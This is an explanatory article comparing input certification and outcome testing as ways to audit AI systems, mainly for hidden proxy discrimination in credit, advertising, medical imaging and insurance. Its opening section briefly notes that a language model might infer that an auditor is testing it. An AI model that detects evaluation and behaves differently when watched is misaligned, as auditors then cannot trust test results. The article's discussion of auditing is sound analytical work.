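# Input certification and outcome testing as ways to verify AI behavior

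## What do input certification and outcome testing each check?

In input certification, an auditor inspects what an AI system receives, or what its developer trained it on, and infers something about its behavior. In outcome testing, the auditor runs the system on a set of cases and measures its outputs or their effects. For example, a bank certifies inputs when it vouches for its credit model because the model never receives an applicant's sex. A regulator tests outcomes when it runs the same model on a set of applicants and compares the scores of men and women.

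Both methods are older than machine learning and developed largely in anti-discrimination law. Now, a model trained on many facts about a person can often infer a fact that nobody gave it, called a hidden attribute. A credit model might infer a borrower's age. A language model might infer the sex of an anonymous text's author, or that an auditor is currently testing it. This ability creates different problems for each method.

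### A lender with about 40 facts on each borrower

An example from consumer credit helps define the terms. In *The Input Fallacy*, a 2022 law review article on credit pricing, Gillis built a hypothetical lender with records on 2,000 past mortgage borrowers. Each record has a little over 40 variables, such as income, debt payments relative to income and loan length. A machine-learning algorithm searches the records for patterns associated with default and produces a function that takes the same variables for a new applicant and returns a probability of default. The lender uses this probability to set the interest rate. The borrower data come from real mortgage applications in Boston, but Gillis simulated the defaults, so her figures show how a method works and do not describe any actual lender.

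Each of the 40-odd variables is an input. The target is the quantity that the algorithm learns to predict, in this case whether a borrower defaulted. The output is what the finished model returns for a new applicant, such as a 4 percent risk of default. The target and the output are easy to confuse, but the choice of target can itself cause harm. If the lender had trained its model to predict which applicants its loan officers used to approve, the model would reproduce the officers' prejudices, even if none of the inputs were objectionable. Even with a well-chosen target, the data are incomplete, because a lender observes defaults only among the people it lent to.

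A protected attribute is a personal characteristic on which the law restricts decisions. In US lending, these include race, religion, sex, marital status and age. A proxy is an input, or a combination of inputs, that carries information about a protected or hidden attribute. Zip code is the standard example of a proxy for race. Less obvious proxies arise wherever habits differ between groups. Gillis notes, for example, that older borrowers tend to use cash more and to have less documented credit history. A record of someone's purchases can therefore partly indicate their age.

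The AUC is the usual measure of how well a set of inputs predicts which of two groups a person belongs to. It is the chance that a predictor ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gillis used the other variables in the Boston file to predict whether a borrower was older than the area's median, and got an AUC of 0.84. For marital status, the AUC was 0.9. These values are high for a file of mostly traditional loan variables. They reflect redundant encoding, which means that several inputs contain the same information, so it can be recovered from the others when one is deleted.

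### Three grades of input rule

Proposals for regulating what goes into a model differ mainly in how much they shut out, and Gillis sorts them into three grades.

The mildest rule excludes only the protected attribute. The lender deletes the race column before training, and an auditor confirms that it is gone. In 2019, after a complaint that a man had received a credit line twenty times higher than his wife's, Goldman Sachs replied that its algorithms "do not know your gender" and so could not have discriminated against her. As in input certification, the bank relied on a list of inputs to conclude how the model had treated her, without examining her case.

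A stricter rule also excludes proxies, so the lender must delete the zip code and anything else that closely tracks race. Mikella Hurley and Julius Adebayo drafted a model bill that would stop credit scores from giving weight to data points, or combinations of them, that correlate highly with characteristics such as race or age. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed something similar in 2019. Under its draft, a lender could answer a discrimination claim by showing that its algorithm did not materially rely on substitutes or close proxies for protected groups. The department dropped the passage from its final rule a year later. Enforcing a rule like this is harder than checking for a missing column, because the auditor first needs a criterion for what counts as a proxy. Some proposals count any input that correlates highly with the protected attribute. Others count only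 inputs that add little or nothing to the prediction beyond standing in for that attribute. Under the second definition, even the zip code might be allowed, since local house prices affect the risk of default.

The strictest rule allows only preapproved inputs, as Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz have proposed for insurance. The lender's approved list might contain income, the debt-to-income ratio and the terms of the loan, and the lender would have to drop the other thirty-odd variables. Auditing becomes easy again, because an auditor only has to compare the model's inputs with the list. But in Gillis's simulation, a model limited to a short list of traditional inputs predicted default less accurately. In practice, such a list could also shut out applicants with no credit history, whose rent or utility payments may be the best evidence that they pay on time.

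All of these rules govern what a model receives about an applicant. A certificate can also cover the model's training data. For that, the auditor checks where the 2,000 records came from, which borrowers they include, and whether "default" in the file means a missed payment or somebody's opinion. Gillis thinks the bias against women in Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool probably came from a history of mostly male hiring. That is a defect in the training records, and checking the inputs for a "sex" column would not reveal it. The developer of a language model issues the same kind of certificate when it attests that it filtered a class of documents out of the training text.

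### What an outcome test involves

An outcome test holds the model fixed, runs it on chosen cases and compares the results. In Gillis's proposed version for credit, the lender first chooses its inputs and algorithm. The regulator then applies the finished pricing rule to a dataset of hypothetical borrowers and checks whether prices differ between groups. Gillis suggests that the regulator could withhold the dataset from the lender before the test, presumably so that nobody can tune the model to it. If the lender retrains the model after the test, the result applies only to the old version.

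Regulators could rarely do this with human lenders. When a loan officer set the final terms face to face, no one knew the price until the applicant had gone through the process. An automated pricing rule exists before the lender makes its first loan, and regulators can use it to calculate as many prices as they like.

Gillis leaves the exact standard for comparison open, since lawyers disagree about what counts as discrimination, but she identifies two things a test can check. One is whether borrowers who are alike in the respects that ought to matter pay the same price. The other is whether the model widens or narrows the gap between groups relative to some baseline, such as the lender's previous pricing method.

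Her own simulation shows how the two methods can give different results for the same model. She trained the lender's algorithm without the race variable, so it would pass the mildest input rule. But when she ran it on 2,000 borrowers who were not in the training data, its predicted risks were lower for white applicants than for minority applicants. Both results can hold because the input check and the comparison of scores test different things, and US law has a doctrine for each.

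### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means deciding differently because of a protected attribute. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibit it in lending. Redlining, the refusal of credit to people from mostly minority neighborhoods, is the classic case. A lender who charged one sex more because sex helped predict default would very likely still break the law. The legal question is whether the attribute helped cause the decision, and checking the inputs seems to answer it. If the model never received the applicant's race, it is hard to see how race could have affected the price. Gillis sees this proof as the particular attraction of excluding protected attributes from an algorithm, since a human loan officer who had seen the applicant could never offer it.

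Disparate impact concerns a neutral practice that burdens a protected group more than others and lacks sufficient justification. The doctrine entered US law in 1971 with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a case about an employer that required a high school diploma and an aptitude test. A plaintiff first shows that a practice led to worse outcomes for a protected group. The defendant may then offer a business justification, and the plaintiff may reply that a less discriminatory practice would have served the same end. The first step compares outcomes, so inspecting inputs cannot establish it. But in 2015 the Supreme Court held that a statistical disparity is not enough unless the plaintiff can point to the policy that caused it. Gillis observes that even these cases therefore soon return to inputs. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity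 Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability, according to its *12 CFR Part 1002* page. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that this change is in force but under challenge in court. KPMG (2026) notes that liability under the Fair Housing Act is unchanged.

### What each verdict claims

The lender's model *f* computes a score from inputs *x*. A certificate that the protected attribute *a* is absent from those inputs establishes that the score is *f*(*x*), a function of *x* alone. Two applicants with the same *x* therefore get the same score, whatever their race. This holds for every applicant, including future ones, and the auditor can know it without testing a sample.

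But people usually draw a wider conclusion from it. Goldman Sachs claimed that its algorithms could not discriminate by sex, which goes further than claiming that a man and a woman with identical records would get identical credit lines. To get from the narrow claim to the wide one, an auditor has to assume that *x* carries no usable information about *a*, and confirming that a column is missing gives no evidence for that assumption. The two stricter grades of input rule are meant to make the assumption true by shrinking *x*.

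An outcome test measures a model's outputs on a set of cases. For example, an auditor might take the average of *f*(*x*) over the minority borrowers in a test file and subtract the average over the white borrowers. A gap shows up whether it comes from one obvious proxy or thirty faint ones, and even if someone filled in the input certificate incorrectly. But the result guarantees nothing about untested cases, so to apply it to future applicants, the auditor must assume they resemble those in the file.

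Part of the risk in that step is sampling error. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 test borrowers belong to a minority and the lender approves about half of all applicants. The measured gap in approval rates then has a margin of error of roughly 7 percentage points, which is wide enough to hide a difference that many people would care about. Testing more cases shrinks the margin, but it doesn't address the risk that the mix of applicants changes or that the model behaves differently on test cases than on real ones.

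Regulators have good reasons to want each kind of evidence. An input rule is easy to enforce, since the auditor mostly needs documentation of which variables the model uses. It applies before the lender makes any loans, and the lender knows in advance exactly what to do. It also requires no data on anyone's race, which matters a lot in practice because the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act restricts lenders from collecting certain protected information.

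An outcome test measures the harm itself, such as any extra amount that minority borrowers pay. An auditor can also run it before deployment, as Gillis proposes, but she needs suitable cases and must know which group each borrower belongs to. Gillis could compare white and minority applicants only because her test file still contained the race column she had withheld from the model. A lender that deletes race from all its records, not just from the model's inputs, makes it easier to certify the inputs but much harder to test the outcomes.

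## How can a model use an attribute that was removed from its inputs?

A model can infer a removed attribute from traces of it in the remaining data, and a detailed dataset usually contains some. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) calls this redundant encoding and lists it among discriminatory practices, as a way around "fairness through blindness", the policy of ignoring attributes such as sex or race. In its online advertising example, months or years of browsing may leave membership in a group "embedded holographically in the history", meaning that the whole record reveals it although no single entry does. The paper also says that deleting the "sex" and "interested in" fields from a Facebook profile would almost surely fail to hide that a man is gay, citing an informal study that predicted men's sexual orientation from that of their male friends. It describes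 redlining as an older form of the same practice.

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro dismissed "fairness through unawareness" on the same ground and credited the observation to work from 2008. Neither passage explains how information about the removed attribute gets from the remaining columns into a model's score. An explanation has to cover both proxy reconstruction, which is the recovery of a removed attribute from the remaining inputs, and what the model does with the recovered attribute.

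### Many weak clues

Suppose a lender's file contains *n* yes/no inputs, such as whether the applicant owns a car. Each is "yes" for 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other. The groups are equal in size, and the inputs are independent within each group. A single input only weakly predicts an applicant's group. A guess based on it is right 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss, and the input's correlation with group membership is 0.2.

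A simple rule is to guess the first group when more than half the inputs are yes, and to toss a coin for ties. This rule is right about 81 percent of the time with 20 inputs and about 98 percent with 100. With 100 inputs, one group averages 60 yeses and the other 40, while individuals typically differ from their group's average by about 5, so the two ranges barely overlap. Adding inputs separates the groups more clearly because the gap between the averages grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the individual spread grows only with its square root. The encoding is called redundant because deleting any one of the 100 inputs makes almost no difference to the result.

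The result in this example depends heavily on the inputs being independent. Real inputs overlap, since income, savings and home value partly record the same fact, so a hundred of them may carry much less information than a hundred independent inputs. If every pair of inputs had a correlation of just 0.1 within each group, accuracy would level off a little below 75 percent, however many inputs the lender added. But real files also contain inputs that predict the attribute much better than the 60/40 inputs in this example, and researchers have recovered attributes from data as different as mortgage files and X-rays.

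### An input that absorbs the missing effect

A model can put this information to work without ever producing a guess about anyone's group. Linear regression shows how. Suppose a borrower's risk of default is

0.05 + 0.02*X* + 0.10*A*

where *A* is 1 for members of a protected group and 0 for everyone else, and *X* is an ordinary yes/no input, say whether the borrower changed jobs in the past year. Changing jobs adds 2 percentage points of risk, and group membership adds 10. The groups are equal in size, and *X* is 1 for 75 percent of group *A* = 1 but only 25 percent of group *A* = 0.

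The lender deletes *A* and fits the model again. Among borrowers who changed jobs, three quarters belong to group *A* = 1 and have a 17 percent risk of default, while the other quarter have a 7 percent risk, so 14.5 percent of job changers default. Among borrowers who kept their jobs, the proportions are reversed and 7.5 percent default. The new model reproduces these two rates, so its coefficient on *X* is 0.07, up from 0.02. Changing jobs is no riskier than before. The extra 0.05 comes from *A*, which now affects the score through *X*.

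If the lender used *A*, the average predicted risks of the two groups would differ by 11 points. With *A* deleted, they differ by 3.5 points. The job variable's own effect accounts for 1 of those points, because the share of people who changed jobs is 50 percentage points higher in one group and each change adds 2 points of risk. The other 2.5 points still come from the deleted attribute. Yang and Dobbie, in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, distinguish the direct effects of race, which come from using race itself, from proxy effects, which come from using its correlates.

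Econometricians call this shift in the coefficient omitted-variable bias. *Fairness-aware machine learning* (2017) sets up the general case with a true relationship *y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x* + *βs* + *e*, where *x* is a legitimate input, *s* is the sensitive one and *e* is random noise. If an analyst fits the regression without *s*, the coefficient on *x* tends toward

*b*₁ + *β* · Cov(*x*, *s*) / Var(*x*)

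The ratio is the slope from a regression of *s* on *x*. In the loan example it is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.5 gives the 0.07. The distortion disappears if either factor in the second term is zero. *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (2018) explains that, for the distortion to occur, the missing variable has to affect the outcome and correlate with a variable that stays in the analysis.

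With several inputs, the ratio is replaced by the coefficients from regressing *s* on all of them. In effect, the blind model adds *β* times the best linear guess at the missing attribute, and even weakly related inputs improve that guess. Suppose the risk of default is 0.05 + 0.10*A*, and the lender has only the 60/40 inputs, none of which affects default. The true gap between the groups is 10 percentage points. A regression without *A* predicts a gap of 0.4 points from one input, 4.5 points from 20 and 8.1 points from 100. With 100 inputs, each coefficient is only about 0.004, so no single input looks important.

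A model can also use proxies for a protected attribute because some other variable is missing from its inputs. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) considers models that score applicants from a numerical summary of their text. If women do more public service and the summary fails to capture it, the model will use features that vary with gender as a substitute for public service. Its scores will then shift with an applicant's apparent gender, even if the people who labeled the training data were unbiased.

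### Keeping the attribute in order to neutralize it

As a remedy, Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed fitting the model with *A* included and then averaging *A* out of the predictions. Including *A* in the fit keeps its effect out of the coefficient on *X*. In the loan example, the fitted model is 0.05 + 0.02*X* + 0.10*A*. For every new applicant, the lender replaces *A* with its population average of 0.5, which leaves 0.10 + 0.02*X*, so the lender never uses the applicant's own group in the calculation.

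| Borrower | Actual risk | Model without *A* | Model with *A* averaged out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* = 0, *X* = 0 | 5% | 7.5% | 10% |
| *A* = 0, *X* = 1 | 7% | 14.5% | 12% |
| *A* = 1, *X* = 0 | 15% | 7.5% | 10% |
| *A* = 1, *X* = 1 | 17% | 14.5% | 12% |
| Average gap between groups | 11 points | 3.5 points | 1 point |

Simply deleting the attribute can cause errors that don't appear in group averages, as in the second row. Someone outside the protected group who changed jobs has a risk of 7 percent, but the blind model predicts 14.5 percent because most people with that record are in the protected group.

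Averaging *A* out makes the model somewhat less accurate. The blind model's typical error (the root mean square distance from a borrower's actual risk) is 4.3 points, and the averaged model's is 5.0. But a lender who also deleted *X*, because it is a proxy, would have to quote everyone 11 percent, and the typical error would rise to 5.6 points. This ordering matches Pope and Sydnor's claim that their method eliminates proxy effects while preserving accuracy better than banning the contentious variables outright. They illustrated the method with data from a US system that profiles people claiming unemployment benefits.

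Insurance mathematicians have extended the idea beyond linear models. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes Lindholm and colleagues' "discrimination-free price". To calculate it, an insurer estimates a customer's expected loss under each value of the attribute, then averages the results with fixed weights. The weights are usually each value's share of the population, though an insurer or regulator could justify others. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) list a similar remedy for proxy discrimination, which would require firms to use models that isolate the predictive power of the permitted variables.

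The method is hard to reconcile with input certification. It needs *A* in the training data, and lenders are often not allowed to collect *A*. An auditor who checks whether *A* entered the training process would fail this model and pass the blind one, even though the blind model's gap is more than three times as large. The method also leaves the 1-point gap that comes from the job variable itself. Whether that gap is acceptable is a legal question that the calculation can't settle.

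### Recoverable, useful and used

If an auditor can predict race from a loan file with a high AUC, race is recoverable from that file, but the lender's model doesn't necessarily use it. For the model to use it, race must also help predict the target once the other inputs are known, and the model must have learned that relationship.

Changing the numbers in the loan example separates these conditions. If *A* has no effect on default, the true risk is 0.05 + 0.02*X*. An auditor can still guess a borrower's group from *X* with 75 percent accuracy, but deleting *A* leaves the coefficient on *X* at 0.02 because *A* had no effect for *X* to absorb. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) gives a similar insurance example, in which the price that ignores the protected attribute equals the price that uses it. If instead *A* adds its 10 points of risk but *X* is equally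 common in both groups, *A* would be useful but the model cannot recover it. The lender's predictions get worse, and the predicted gap between the groups is zero.

A model may also not use an attribute that is both recoverable and useful. Pope and Sydnor's averaged model is designed not to use it, and a model too simple to pick up the pattern may not use it either. Showing that a model uses the attribute therefore requires examining the model itself. One check is to put *A* back and refit. If the coefficient on *X* falls from 0.07 to 0.02, the original coefficient included some of the effect of *A*. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) treats such a shift as direct evidence that an input acts as a proxy.

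This check is less reliable when inputs nearly duplicate each other. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) gives the example of ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients. With two near-duplicate inputs, it may assign each a coefficient of 0.5, but with only one of them, it assigns that input a coefficient of 1. An auditor could then conclude that either input is a proxy for the other, depending on which one she started with.

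Whether better data will help also depends on why the attribute is useful. Gillis notes that race may predict default only because it correlates with something the lender cannot see, such as wealth. A blind algorithm will then tend to rely on signs of wealth, and as the data improve, race adds less and less to its predictions. But some protected attributes may affect default directly. Marital status, for example, could affect whether a borrower keeps paying a mortgage that exceeds the value of the house. Richer data only make such an attribute easier to recover, and Gillis expects that a blind algorithm could eventually become indistinguishable from one that is given the attribute. The distinction seems right to me in principle but hard to apply, since she concedes that nobody can perfectly establish which attributes are causal.

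Removing an attribute can even widen the gap between groups. In another of Gillis's simulations, colleges discriminate against minority applicants, so lacking a degree is weaker evidence of low ability for minority borrowers than for others. A model that includes race can adjust for this. Without race, the model treats a missing degree the same way for everyone and overstates minority borrowers' risk.

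None of this requires anyone to intend it. A blind model's best prediction for an applicant with inputs *x* is the average outcome among people with those inputs, and that average always breaks down as

E[*Y* | *x*] = Σₐ E[*Y* | *x*, *a*] · P(*a* | *x*)

The last term is the probability that someone with inputs *x* belongs to group *a*. For job changers in the loan example, the sum is 0.75 × 17 percent plus 0.25 × 7 percent, or 14.5 percent. The training algorithm never performs this calculation. It only matches the default rate among job changers, which already reflects the group proportions. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) describes inference of the protected attribute as implicit in the definition of a blind price. An investigator would find no step that estimates race in the lender's code and no plan to estimate it in the lender's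 emails. Dwork and colleagues had warned that the user, the advertising network and the advertisers might all be unaware of an encoding.

### Usable information

Whether an attribute can be recovered also depends on who is trying to recover it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of coded messages intercepted from an enemy. Under standard information theory, the messages contain a lot of information about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt them. But an observer who can't break the code learns almost nothing from them. Under the same theory, processing data can never add information about anything else, yet decrypting the messages makes them more useful to a reader.

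Their definition therefore names the observer. Let *V* be a predictive family, the set of models that the observer is able to use, such as all linear models. Let *H*ᵥ(*A*) be the lowest average error that any model in *V* can achieve when it predicts *A* without seeing the inputs, and let *H*ᵥ(*A* | *X*) be the lowest it can achieve with them. The error here is the logarithmic penalty for assigning a low probability to what turns out to be true. The usable information is the improvement:

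*I*ᵥ(*X* → *A*) = *H*ᵥ(*A*) − *H*ᵥ(*A* | *X*)

In the file with 100 weak clues, the groups are equal in size, so an observer who sees no inputs has 1 bit of uncertainty about which group each person belongs to. The usable information is about 0.03 bits if the observer's models can read only one input, and about 0.92 bits if they can combine all 100. In other files, an attribute can be inferred only from combinations of inputs, so a model that weighs each input separately gets no information about it.

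Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging a family of models never raises the lowest error it can achieve. A more capable family can therefore predict a removed attribute, such as sex, at least as well as a weaker family it contains. This result applies to the best model in each family, but a complex model trained on few records may overfit and do worse in practice.

They also tested whether one kind of predictor could recover an attribute that a developer had tried to hide from another kind. They used three datasets common in fairness research: census records with gender as the sensitive attribute, German credit records with age, and health records with combinations of age and gender. For each dataset, they transformed the inputs into features trained to let one family of predictors extract as little as possible about the attribute. The families were a method that guesses from nearby training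 examples, a two-layer neural network and a three-layer one. Each family usually extracted less from features trained to resist it than from features trained to resist the others. In one case, the two-layer network predicted the attribute with an AUC of 0.857 from features trained to hide it from the nearby-examples method.

That network was small even by the standards of 2020, so the leak did not depend on an unusually powerful attacker. The attacker only had to be a different type of model from the predictor the features had been trained against. If an auditor tries to predict race with a simple regression and fails, the lender's own model may still be able to, because it may be of another type.

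Prince and Schwarcz expect proxy discrimination to become a more fundamental challenge as AI systems get smarter and datasets get bigger. Usable information gives one reason to expect this, at least for attributes that help predict the target. In the example where *A* alone raised the risk of default by 10 points, a linear model with 100 weak clues reproduced 8.1 points of the gap. The risk of default actually follows an S-shaped curve as the number of yeses increases, and a model flexible enough to fit that curve would reproduce more than 9 points from the same file.

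## What happened when protected attributes were removed from real systems?

Deleting a protected attribute has left the gap between groups almost unchanged in some systems, widened it in others and narrowed it in a few. The most direct way to measure the effect is to build the same model with and without the attribute and compare the results for each group. Gillis and Spiess did this in *Big Data and Discrimination* with the Boston mortgage data that Gillis later used in her own article.

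### A mortgage lender with and without race

They trained a random forest, an algorithm that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 2,000 clients and applied it to 2,000 new ones. When the inputs included race, the predicted risks of white, Black and Hispanic borrowers differed. When they left race out, much of the difference remained. They then removed the ten variables that correlated most with race, and the gap shrank but did not close. Gillis repeated this last step with two groups and got a similar result. She attributes part of the shrinkage to the model having fewer variables to distinguish people by, which makes its predictions more similar for everyone.

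She and Spiess simulated the defaults, which limits what this result can show. The Boston file records mortgage applications from 1990 and whether the lender approved them, but not whether borrowers repaid. They therefore fitted a model of approval on about 50 characteristics, leaving out race and ethnicity, and rescaled it so that the overall default rate matched a published figure. The simulated defaults may therefore reflect the judgment of loan officers in 1990 as much as the behavior of borrowers. The simulation also assumes that race has no direct effect on default.

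Under that assumption, deleting race should change little, because race adds nothing to the prediction once the other inputs are known. The remaining gap mostly reflects group differences in factors such as income, debt and credit history. It shows that a race-blind model can still produce different prices for different groups, but not that the forest reconstructed race. The evidence for reconstruction is that the other variables predicted age and marital status accurately (AUCs of 0.84 and 0.9). Gillis regards these figures as a lower bound, since real lenders can add data on shopping, phones and social media.

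Removing a protected attribute can also widen a gap, as in Gillis's example of a lender that judges ability by college attendance when colleges discriminate against minority applicants. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of each group has high ability and a 4 percent risk of default, and the other half has low ability and a 12 percent risk, so both groups average 8 percent. Among white borrowers, 80 percent of the high-ability half and 20 percent of the low-ability half attended college. Discrimination halves both rates for minority borrowers. Borrowers who attended have a 5.6 percent risk in either group. Among those who did not, the risk is 10.4 percent for white borrowers but 8.8 percent for minority borrowers, because a larger share of the minority non-attendees are high-ability people whom colleges turned away.

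A model that includes race can use both figures, and its average prediction is 8 percent for each group. If 80 percent of the training borrowers are white, a race-blind model assigns a risk of about 10 percent to everyone who did not attend. Its average prediction is then 7.8 percent for white borrowers and 8.9 percent for minority borrowers, a gap of about one percentage point, although the true gap is zero.

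Gillis concludes that nobody can tell in advance whether including a protected attribute will narrow or widen a gap. She thinks it is unlikely to narrow the gap when the attribute is directly related to the outcome, and she doubts that a US lender could legally include race even to reduce disparities.

### Facebook's two audience tools

A lawsuit gave outsiders a rare chance to compare two versions of a commercial algorithm. Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool takes an advertiser's list of people, known as the source audience, and finds other users who resemble them. In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook, arguing that its advertising platform violated the Fair Housing Act. In a March 2019 settlement, Facebook agreed to change the tool for housing, job and credit ads. The new version, Special Ad Audiences, does not use users' age, gender, relationship status,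 religious views, school, political views, interests or zip code. The original tool remained available for other ads.

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, gave both tools the same source audiences and compared the results. To test gender, they used public voter records from New York to make seven lists of 10,000 people, with the share of men ranging from 0 to 100 percent. From each list, each tool produced an audience of about 2.3 million US users. The researchers then paid to show an identical ad to every audience and recorded who saw it. They chose a neutral ad for Google's search engine because Facebook automatically detected job, housing and credit ads and did not allow the original tool to be used for them.

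When the source list contained only women, 96.1 percent of the people who saw the ad through the original tool were women, compared with 91.2 percent through the modified one. When the list contained only men, over 99 percent of the people who saw the ad through the original tool were men, compared with over 95 percent through the modified one. For some of the mixed lists, the difference between the tools was too small to distinguish from chance. With both tools, the age of the people reached also tracked the age of the source audience, although for a list of people aged 65 and over, the modified tool reached people who were up to six years younger on average.

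Studying race required another method, because Facebook did not report the race of the people who saw an ad. Zang notes in *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity* that Facebook doesn't ask users for their race. The settlement could therefore only remove possible proxies for it, such as zip code and interests.

Sapiezynski and colleagues built source lists of 10,000 Black or 10,000 white voters from North Carolina, where registration forms ask for race. They also built two reference lists of 900,000 other voters, one Black and one white. Facebook estimates how many people an ad could reach in a day, and it lets advertisers exclude one list from another. In the paper's worked example, an audience had a daily reach of 397,000, which fell to 360,000 when the researchers excluded the white reference list. The audience therefore included about 37,000 people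 from that list, or about 46 percent of the list's total daily reach of 81,000.

| Source list | Tool | Share of Black reference list in audience | Share of white reference list in audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Original | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Modified | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Original | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Modified | 10.4% | 35.8% |

With the Black source list, a Black voter was about 3.8 times as likely as a white voter to be in the original tool's audience, and about 5.1 times as likely to be in the modified tool's. When the researchers repeated the test with other random lists, the modified tool was slightly but significantly more skewed than the original for Black source lists, and they found no significant difference for white ones.

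These figures cover only some voters in one state, while each audience was drawn from the whole country. The race of most people in each audience is unknown, and Sapiezynski and colleagues call the result suggestive. But Zang found the same pattern in January 2020 and January 2021, using reference lists of a million Black and a million white voters. Both tools favored whichever of the two races dominated the source list. The skew grew when he limited the source list to people with racially stereotypical names or zip codes, even though the modified tool ignored users' zip codes.

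A source list made up entirely of women is an extreme test. The tool looks for what the people on the list have in common, which here is mainly their gender, so it can use any trace of gender in users' online behavior. To see what might happen with a more realistic list, Sapiezynski and colleagues posed as an employer looking for people similar to its current staff. They generated 12 million possible Facebook staff email addresses, about 11,000 of which matched real accounts, and gave the list to the modified tool. Men made up 88 percent of the people who then saw a generic job ad, compared with 54 percent for an audience based on random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48 percent of the first group and 15 percent of the second. The ad's audience was also more male than Facebook's workforce, which the company had reported was 63 percent male. This was a single experiment with one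 employer, and other companies' lists might produce smaller skews.

Part of the skew arose after the tool had chosen the audience. With one audience based on random users, men made up 66 percent of those who saw an ad for jobs in artificial intelligence but 28 percent of those who saw one for supermarket jobs. A separate Facebook algorithm predicts which members of an audience will find an ad relevant, and the settlement's list of removed inputs did not apply to it. An auditor who certified only the audience tool would have missed this part of the skew.

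According to Sapiezynski and colleagues, Facebook removed the inputs as it had promised, but the skews remained. They do not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement or building the modified tool incorrectly. The company, now Meta, later agreed to retire the tool in a 2022 settlement that set targets for outcomes.

### Race in X-rays

Medical images don't list a patient's race, and radiologists have generally assumed that nobody can tell it from the image. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. Some of these tests used images from hospitals that had not supplied the training data, so the networks were not relying only on patterns specific to one hospital.

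The researchers then looked for the proxy. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55. Breast density and age together reached 0.61, and the diagnoses attached to the X-rays did no better. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached about 0.65, far below the 0.95 or more that the networks achieved from the images. Because average bone density differs between racial groups, the researchers also removed the brightness information that shows bone, but the AUC for identifying Black patients stayed around 0.95.

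They also degraded the images, which is roughly the equivalent of deleting columns from a loan file:

- At a resolution of 160 by 160 pixels or higher, the AUC stayed above 0.95. Even at 4 by 4 pixels, the predictions were better than chance.
- Adding noise reduced the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring reduced it to between 0.64 and 0.72.
- Covering the regions that seemed to matter most to the network still left an AUC of at least 0.67.
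- In most cases, a network that saw only one ninth of the image did almost as well as one that saw all of it.
- A filter that kept only fine texture left the network accurate even after a person could no longer make out any anatomy.

These results fit redundant encoding, since most regions of the image contain enough information to identify race. A hospital that tried to remove race by cropping or blurring would probably make the image useless for diagnosis before it succeeded. *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* reports that the source of the signal is unknown, but suggests that it may involve differences in general health and disease severity.

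Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks specifically to predict race, so their results show that race can be recovered from an image, but not that a network trained to find pneumonia uses it. Earlier work by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, which the paper cites, had already given some reason for concern. In that work, diagnostic models that received only the X-ray wrongly labeled Black and female patients as healthy more often than white and male ones. But unequal error rates can have other causes, such as differences in how common a disease is among the patients tested.

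Glocker, Jones and colleagues addressed this point in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023). A common way to check whether a diagnostic network encodes race is to keep its internal features fixed and train a new final layer to predict race from them. They argued that accurate predictions are not enough to show that the network uses race to make its diagnoses, since the new layer may be reading information that the diagnostic layer ignores. When they resampled the test patients so that the groups matched better in make-up and disease rates, part of the difference in error rates disappeared.

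Later work has found stronger signs that models use the demographic information they encode. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yuzhe Yang, Zhang and colleagues reported that diagnostic models rely on demographic shortcuts. Correcting the shortcuts made the models fairer on patients like those in the training data, but the improvement often did not carry over to new hospitals. The models that stayed fairest there tended to encode less demographic information. A 2025 study led by Yang, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, found that general-purpose models strongly encoded demographic information and missed disease in marginalized groups more often than radiologists did, with still higher rates among Black women. The 2025 result is a correlation, so Glocker's objection still applies to it. The 2024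 correction experiments are harder to explain if the models ignore what they encode.

### Car insurance without sex

European insurers once charged young men much more than young women for car insurance, because young men have more and costlier accidents. A 2004 EU directive included an exemption that allowed this where accurate statistics supported it. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the exemption in March 2011, in a case brought by the Belgian consumer group Test-Achats. From December 21, 2012, insurers could no longer use sex to price new policies.

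Since the ruling, a man and a woman who give an insurer identical answers get the same quote, but the gap between what men and women pay on average has widened. In *How an EU gender equality ruling widened inequality* (2017), Patrick Collinson of the Guardian reported, using figures from the British price-comparison site Confused.com, that men paid about £27 a year more than women just before the change and about £101 more four years later.

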